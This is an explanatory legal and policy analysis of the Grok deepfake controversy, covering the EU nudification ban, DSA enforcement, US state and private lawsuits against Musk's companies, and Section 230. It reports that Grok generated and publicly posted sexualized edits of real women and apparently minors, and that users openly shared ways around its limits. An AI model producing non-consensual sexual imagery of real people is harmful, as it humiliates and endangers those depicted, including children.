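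A general image tool such as Grok Imagine can produce forbidden pictures without being built to do so. The EU ban therefore covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures as well as those made to undress people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

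The ban is a useful change for a case like Grok's because it lets a regulator ask directly whether the tool had reasonable safeguards, while the DSA requires the Commission to ask whether X assessed its risks properly. The ban also covers the app and website. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request in Reuters' test, so Grok's maker would struggle to claim that refusal was unreasonable or technically impossible.

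But a bikini covers the "intimate parts", so a system whose images go no further than swimwear may comply. A picture that puts a child in a bikini could also fall outside the provision on children, because the EU definition of CSAM that it borrows centers on sexual conduct and sexual organs. The ban also came too late for the January images, which regulators have to judge under the older laws.

In April a Canadian parliamentary committee amended a criminal bill to cover AI-made images of people who are "nearly nude". It rejected a proposal to also cover sexualized or humiliating scenes, such as a person in transparent swimwear or covered in blood. Broader definitions cover more of the images Grok's users made, but they also make it harder for companies and courts to tell which images are criminal.

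### Whether the problem was missing law or missing enforcement

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban. She thinks the DSA already required X to assess Grok and reduce its risks, and that enforcing it vigorously would have done more good than adding another provision. The Commission had some warning. In September 2025, three months before the wave, it had sent X questions about Grok, including about antisemitic posts. It also had X's risk reports, which omitted Grok even though millions of people could see the chatbot on the platform. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own risks should notice when one omits a prominent product.

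She weakens her case by overstating some facts. She treats CCDH's estimate of sexualized images of children as a count of CSAM, and she attributes the size of xAI's safety team to internal documents, but the Post relied on two people. Neither error affects her main point about X's reports.

By contrast, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the ban, said it gives the authorities "the tools to act" if providers fail to deal with systems that violate people's rights, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, he called it an "outright ban" on apps that humiliate and objectify real people, mostly women.

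Each side is right about a different part of Grok. For the Grok account on X, European and British law already imposed relevant duties, but the authorities have been slow to decide whether X met them. For the Grok app and website, Ofcom identified a gap in the law that it could not close itself. The British offense falls between these cases, because Parliament had passed it in 2025 but the government had not yet brought it into force when the images spread.

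NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU on December 3, one day into the ban. That is too soon to judge the ban, but small sites with hidden owners are harder to pursue than X, which has an office in Dublin and a publicly traded parent company. If regulators can't reach a decision about X, they are unlikely to do better against these sites.

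### Musk's charge of censorship

Musk objects to the whole effort. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said on January 9 that all options were on the table, including a ban on X. Musk replied that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship" and called it fascist. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) also reported that he accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. US Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X.

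The objection has some force against blocking X. Millions of people use the network for news and political argument, and a block would cut all of them off because of what some did with one feature. Ofcom acknowledged this in February, when it said that a block would be a significant intervention because of its effect on freedom of expression, and that it was unlikely to seek one routinely. A court could order a block only to prevent significant harm.

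The charge of censorship is much weaker against the investigations. Ofcom is asking whether X took proportionate steps against images that were already illegal to share, and people don't need to undress strangers in photos to express political opinions. Daisy Dixon, whom users had repeatedly targeted with Grok, told the BBC that the charge "just deflects from the issue at hand", which she described as systematic violence against women and girls. The images may also have reduced free expression, since women who expect this treatment have a reason to stop posting pictures of themselves.

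Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the DSA less strictly, which could help explain the Commission's caution. There is no public evidence that this pressure has delayed the Grok case, and it has not stopped the Commission from acting against other American companies. On December 3, the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, in proceedings that had begun in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

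## Lawsuits over whether the safeguards were weak by design

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, arguing, much as the Post had, that they left safeguards out of Grok to win users. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. New Mexico filed its own on December 1. Baltimore, several women and three teenagers from Tennessee had already sued.

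In the reported rulings, no judge has yet evaluated the plaintiffs' allegations about Grok's design. So far, judges have mostly ruled on which court should hear a case and whether the plaintiffs may stay anonymous.

### The case Virginia and Oregon make

Virginia and Oregon both name several of Musk's companies as defendants, including SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called. Virginia sued in Richmond under its Consumer Protection Act, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026), a reprint of the Associated Press report. Oregon sued in Multnomah County, which includes Portland, under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act, according to Focal News' *Oregon AG Dan Rayfield Sues SpaceX Over Grok AI's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). Under laws of this kind, a state has to show that a business misled the public, but doesn't have to prove that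 any one picture was illegal.

Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones also alleges a motive. He writes that the companies wanted to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, so they "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and marketed a "spicy" mode built for nudity. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a more serious charge from the same complaint, that the companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms with CSAM".

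"Stripped out" implies that Grok once had the safeguards and that someone removed them. Elsewhere in the complaint, Jones alleges only that the companies "declined to implement" what other developers used. That is easier to prove, because the Post identified no image filter that xAI had removed. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made a claim closer to the second one. The state's announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), quotes him as saying that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place".

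As evidence that the safeguards were weak by design, Virginia cites Grok's published instructions, including the line about assuming good intent, and xAI's early boast about answering "spicy questions". It also says that users openly shared ways around Grok's limits, that the companies were slow to respond, and that restricting image-making to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable".

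This evidence varies in strength. The instructions are useful to Virginia because xAI wrote and published them, although they matter more for pictures of possible minors than for the bikini edits of adults. The boast dates from 2023, when Grok could not make pictures. X's paid plans gained few subscribers in early 2026, which weakens the argument about profit, though the companies may have hoped for more.

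Jones's description of Grok as "lagging" matches the Post's account of the app rankings. According to AsiaOne, both suits draw on press reports about the tool's rollout, the backlash and the company's response. It is unclear from AsiaOne's description whether those reports include the Post's findings about the waiver and the labeling rules.

### What the companies told consumers

In its suit, Virginia mainly claims that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. One example is X's announcement in January that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Virginia calls such statements "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make the pictures through the separate app and website.

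X can argue that its announcement of the block was accurate as worded, because it referred to "the Grok account". But consumer law generally looks at the impression a statement leaves on an ordinary person, and many people would have understood that Grok no longer did this. Some news headlines gave the same impression. xAI's broader assurance to Canada's privacy commissioner may be less useful to Virginia, which might struggle to treat an answer to a regulator as a statement to consumers.

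Rayfield says the companies promoted Grok as safe, but also that they promoted its missing safeguards as "spicy mode". The companies are likely to exploit this tension by arguing that nobody was deceived if weak limits were the selling point. The states' best answer is that the two messages were about different things, so a customer could believe both. The companies offered adults sexual pictures of invented people in "spicy" mode, while promising in their rules that nobody would sexualize real people or children.

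In a suit filed on March 24, Baltimore uses X's own rules and statements against the company. The city quotes X's rule permitting only "consensually produced and distributed adult nudity or sexual behavior". It also quotes Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, who told a Senate committee in January 2024 that X's ban on child sexual exploitation could cover computer-generated images. The city argues that residents relied on these assurances when they used X and posted family photos there.

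The company's own Grok account was publishing the pictures, which greatly weakens a company's usual defense that a rule for users does not guarantee that every user will obey it.

Some of Baltimore's other evidence is weaker. The city's most specific quotation is a promise that "spicy" mode "does not support uploading photos of real people". The city attributes this to the defendants' marketing, but it cites an archived page from a website that is not at xAI's or Grok's usual addresses. If an outsider ran that site, the companies never made the promise. The city also treats Grok's posts about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the defendants, although a chatbot generated them.

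Baltimore estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 of its residents have X accounts and says they were "directly exposed" to Grok's content or to the risk of becoming its subject. The city reached that figure by scaling down the number of American users by population. Having an account puts someone's photos at risk, but it doesn't show that they saw any of the images.

The city also claims that the companies' conduct is unfair because people can't reasonably avoid the harm. Someone who has never used Grok can still appear in its images. This claim would survive even if a court found no false statement. It also fits the victims' situation better than the deception claim, since a woman whose photo a stranger altered may never have read xAI's policies.

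### What the states and the city want

Virginia asks for $2,500 for each "willful violation", with the number to be proved at trial. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Ten false statements would bring a penalty of $25,000, while one violation for each of a million account holders would bring $2.5 billion. Jones has said he is suing on behalf of the "millions of Virginians" with X accounts, which suggests he will argue for the larger count.

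Oregon wants the company to give up any profits it made from the tool, according to *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized* (Nanguneri, 2026). Those profits may be hard to establish. SpaceX's AI segment was losing money overall in early 2026, so the state may have to work out how much subscription income came from image-making and argue about which costs to deduct.

*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that both states also want stronger safeguards on Grok. An order requiring them could matter more to future victims than the money. Baltimore likewise seeks an order against the practices it describes, along with civil penalties, the companies' profits and repayment to consumers.

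### Ashley St. Clair and the fight over Texas

St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January. She alleges that Grok kept making sexual images of her after she told it publicly that she did not consent, and that it undressed her in a photo taken when she was 14. She argues that Grok is a defective product. She also says that X retaliated by cutting off her account's income.

xAI sued her in Texas for $75,000. KTVZ, carrying a CNN report, explains the company's argument that St. Clair had accepted its terms of service, which send any dispute with xAI to courts in Tarrant County, Texas. The company's claim is therefore that she broke a contract by suing in the wrong place.

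So far the argument has worked against her in New York. In July a federal judge refused to pause the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to step in, finding that she had not shown her request was likely to succeed. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports the ruling without naming the plaintiff, but evidently describes her suit. In August xAI asked the Texas federal court to keep its own suit against her alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

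California judges have been less receptive. In a separate privacy case that month, one ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens don't give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms containing the Texas clause, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports. Without that notice, users can't be said to have agreed to the clause. Many victims can object more simply that they never used Grok.

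Moving a case between Texas and California can change how a court reads the law on platform liability. The two states belong to different federal appeals circuits, and each circuit's earlier decisions bind the trial judges below it.

### The January class action

The South Carolina woman who had to report a bikini edit for days filed a proposed class action in San José on January 23. A class action lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, if the judge approves. She alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to "capitalize" on the demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

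By the summer the case had four plaintiffs, and xAI was trying to halt it, move it to Texas and make the plaintiffs reveal their names, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. A defendant has some legitimate interest in having its accusers publicly named, but naming these women would direct strangers to the images, and St. Clair alleges that complaining brought her "multitudes more".

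On July 30 a judge let the plaintiffs remain anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in late September xAI also lost its attempt to pause the case or move it to Texas. The women can now pursue their claims in California but have not yet won any of them.

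### Three teenagers in Tennessee

Three Tennessee plaintiffs filed another proposed class action in San José on March 16. According to their *Class Action Complaint*, a man one of them knew and trusted used ordinary photos of the girls, including a school yearbook picture, to make sexual images and videos. An anonymous Instagram user found the files on Discord, a chat service, and alerted that plaintiff around December 6, 2025.

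These events happened before X introduced the "Edit image" button and did not involve the Grok account. The teenagers believe the man used another company's app, which sent his requests to xAI's servers under a license. Their case is therefore about whether xAI's model was safe to supply to anyone and doesn't depend on how the images spread on X.

The link to Grok still needs proof. The complaint alleges the licensing arrangement only "on information and belief", meaning the lawyers think it is true but don't yet have direct evidence. They cite an xAI announcement offering its image tool to other developers, but it is dated January 28, 2026, more than seven weeks after the girl received the warning. The plaintiffs will need evidence that the app had access earlier.

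Another California class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI trained Grok on real abuse images and also feeds Grok's own abusive outputs back into training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If internal records confirmed this, they would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than a missing filter. They would also conflict with xAI workers' accounts of a quarantine for such material.

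### Why intent matters to some claims and not to others

The plaintiffs use "weak by design" in two senses, which the law treats differently. One is that xAI chose weak safeguards to attract users. The other is that the design was unsafe, regardless of the company's intent.

| Type of claim | Who brings it | What the plaintiff must show | Whether intent matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading consumers | Virginia, Oregon, Baltimore | A false or misleading message about the product | Often not for a violation, but Virginia's $2,500 penalty requires willfulness |
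| Unfair practice | Baltimore | Harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid | Not usually |
| Defective design, strict liability | Tennessee teenagers, St. Clair | An unsafe design that caused the harm | No |
| Negligent design | Tennessee teenagers | A failure to take reasonable care | No, but xAI must have been able to foresee the harm |
| Federal CSAM claims | Tennessee teenagers | That xAI produced, distributed or possessed the material | Yes, xAI must have acted knowingly |
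| Intentional infliction of distress | Tennessee teenagers | Outrageous conduct that caused severe distress | Yes, or at least recklessness |

A driver injured when her car's fuel tank bursts in a minor collision can sue over the design without proving that the maker wanted fires. She can show that a safer tank was practical and that collisions are foreseeable. For Grok, the equivalent of the safer tank is a rival that refuses, as three did in Reuters' tests.

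The car analogy has limits. xAI can argue that Grok is a service and that product liability law, which developed around physical goods, doesn't apply. It can also argue that the harm came from a criminal's deliberate act, whereas most car crashes are accidents. But a maker can still be liable for deliberate misuse if it was foreseeable, and reporters had publicized Grok's undressing of women in May 2025. Baltimore also cites a warning from that August, when a reporter at The Verge found that "spicy" mode made topless videos of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity.

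Knowledge is harder to prove, because software made the teenagers' images automatically, probably without any xAI employee seeing them. The plaintiffs' lawyers respond that no image model able to make sexual pictures of adults can be prevented from making them of children. If so, anyone who releases such a model knows that it will be used to make sexual pictures of children.

That argument may not be enough for the federal claims, because knowing that a tool will sometimes produce illegal material is different from knowingly producing a particular file. The premise is also too absolute, because a developer that permits nudity can still check photos and outputs, and some checks will succeed. In the complaint, the lawyers also allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards, yet they acknowledge that Grok's instructions prohibited CSAM and list such instructions as one of those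 safeguards.

The claims with the best prospects may therefore leave the Post's main question unanswered, because a jury could find Grok's design defective without deciding whether Musk's push for growth was the cause. Virginia's demand for willful penalties would make motive relevant. If the cases get far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages, test results and labeling guidelines, and question managers under oath. That could produce the documents missing from the Post's account, although settlements might keep them private.

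### Whether Section 230 covers pictures Grok made

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. If someone makes a fake nude with software other than Grok and posts it on X, Section 230 protects X from most civil claims over the post. The law doesn't protect a company from claims over content it helped create, because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of content counts as one of its providers.

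For a bikini edit, the user writes one line of instructions, often about a photo that someone else posted, and Grok generates the new picture. The Tennessee teenagers' lawyers call such a picture "the model's own creation", because the user doesn't control the steps that produce it. Baltimore similarly calls Grok the creator of the images and denies that it is a passive tool.

The company could argue that Grok only carried out a request, since the user chose both the victim and the bikini, and that nobody blames the maker of a word processor for a libelous letter. Courts faced with arguments like this have often asked whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A word processor adds nothing to the libel, but Grok drew the body that the original photo did not show, which is what the victim objects to. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument on that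 test, though a judge could give more weight to the user's instruction.

An earlier ruling in X's favor may now help its opponents. Judge John Mendez cited Section 230 when he struck down a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*, he said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". X can't easily make that argument about pictures that Grok made and posted.

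Calling a claim "deception" won't always avoid Section 230. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September a California judge dismissed a suit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them. Outside scammers had made those apps, whereas xAI's model made the Grok images, so the states' complaints about Grok's own output are probably stronger than their complaints about everything users shared on X.

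If someone makes an image in the Grok app and then uploads it to X, Section 230 might protect X as the host but not xAI as the maker, even though SpaceX owns both. Section 230 is more likely to block claims that X was slow to remove a reported picture than claims about making it, because removal is a publisher's decision.

Section 230 also has exceptions for federal criminal law and, since 2018, for some civil claims over sex trafficking. The trafficking exception may be one reason the Tennessee lawyers claim that xAI profited from a trafficking venture. None of the reported rulings in the Grok cases decides how Section 230 applies to Grok's images.

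### The company's defense and its suits against users

SpaceXSI answered Virginia and Oregon in a public statement. It said that people who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said that after some succeeded, it promptly tightened its protections, which it now adjusts as abusers change tactics. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that those who try to make it should be prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

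Some of this is persuasive. A man who turns a girl's yearbook photo into pornography is responsible for what he does, and no filter will stop everyone. The company can also cite the January joint letter in which Oregon, Virginia and other states acknowledged that xAI's early measures seemed to have reduced the volume of such images, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The states had also asked that users be able to control whether Grok could edit their posts, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. X added a partial version of that control in March.

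But the company's defense doesn't address much of what happened. It describes protections against "explicit" images in Grok Imagine, while the images that spread publicly included many bikini edits that users openly requested from the Grok account. The company's use of "promptly" is also debatable, since xAI first restricted the tool 11 days after X began its crisis protocol.

In July, xAI sued a man it accused of using Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Harrison Dupré calls the lawsuit the first of its kind. By late November, the company had brought at least three federal suits against users.

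These suits may deter some people, and they support the company's argument that the users are the wrongdoers. But to win, xAI has to argue that people made forbidden pictures with Grok, which is evidence that its safeguards failed in those cases. Blaming the users doesn't clear the company either, because a court can hold more than one party responsible for the same harm.

The company also says it reports offenders to the police. Its reports go through NCMEC, which has said that more than 90 percent of them were useless because xAI almost always left out key information, according to Harrison Dupré. xAI says it resubmitted reports after NCMEC complained. It has also tried to block a Minnesota ban on generating nonconsensual deepfakes, but a federal judge refused its request in September, according to The News International's *Musk's xAI loses court bid to block Minnesota’s strict Deepfake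 pornography ban* (2026).

ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* reports that plaintiffs in deepfake cases are increasingly suing AI companies as well as individual users. The Tennessee teenagers allege that xAI profited from supplying the tool that a man they knew used to make the images, and that it left out checks that could have stopped him.
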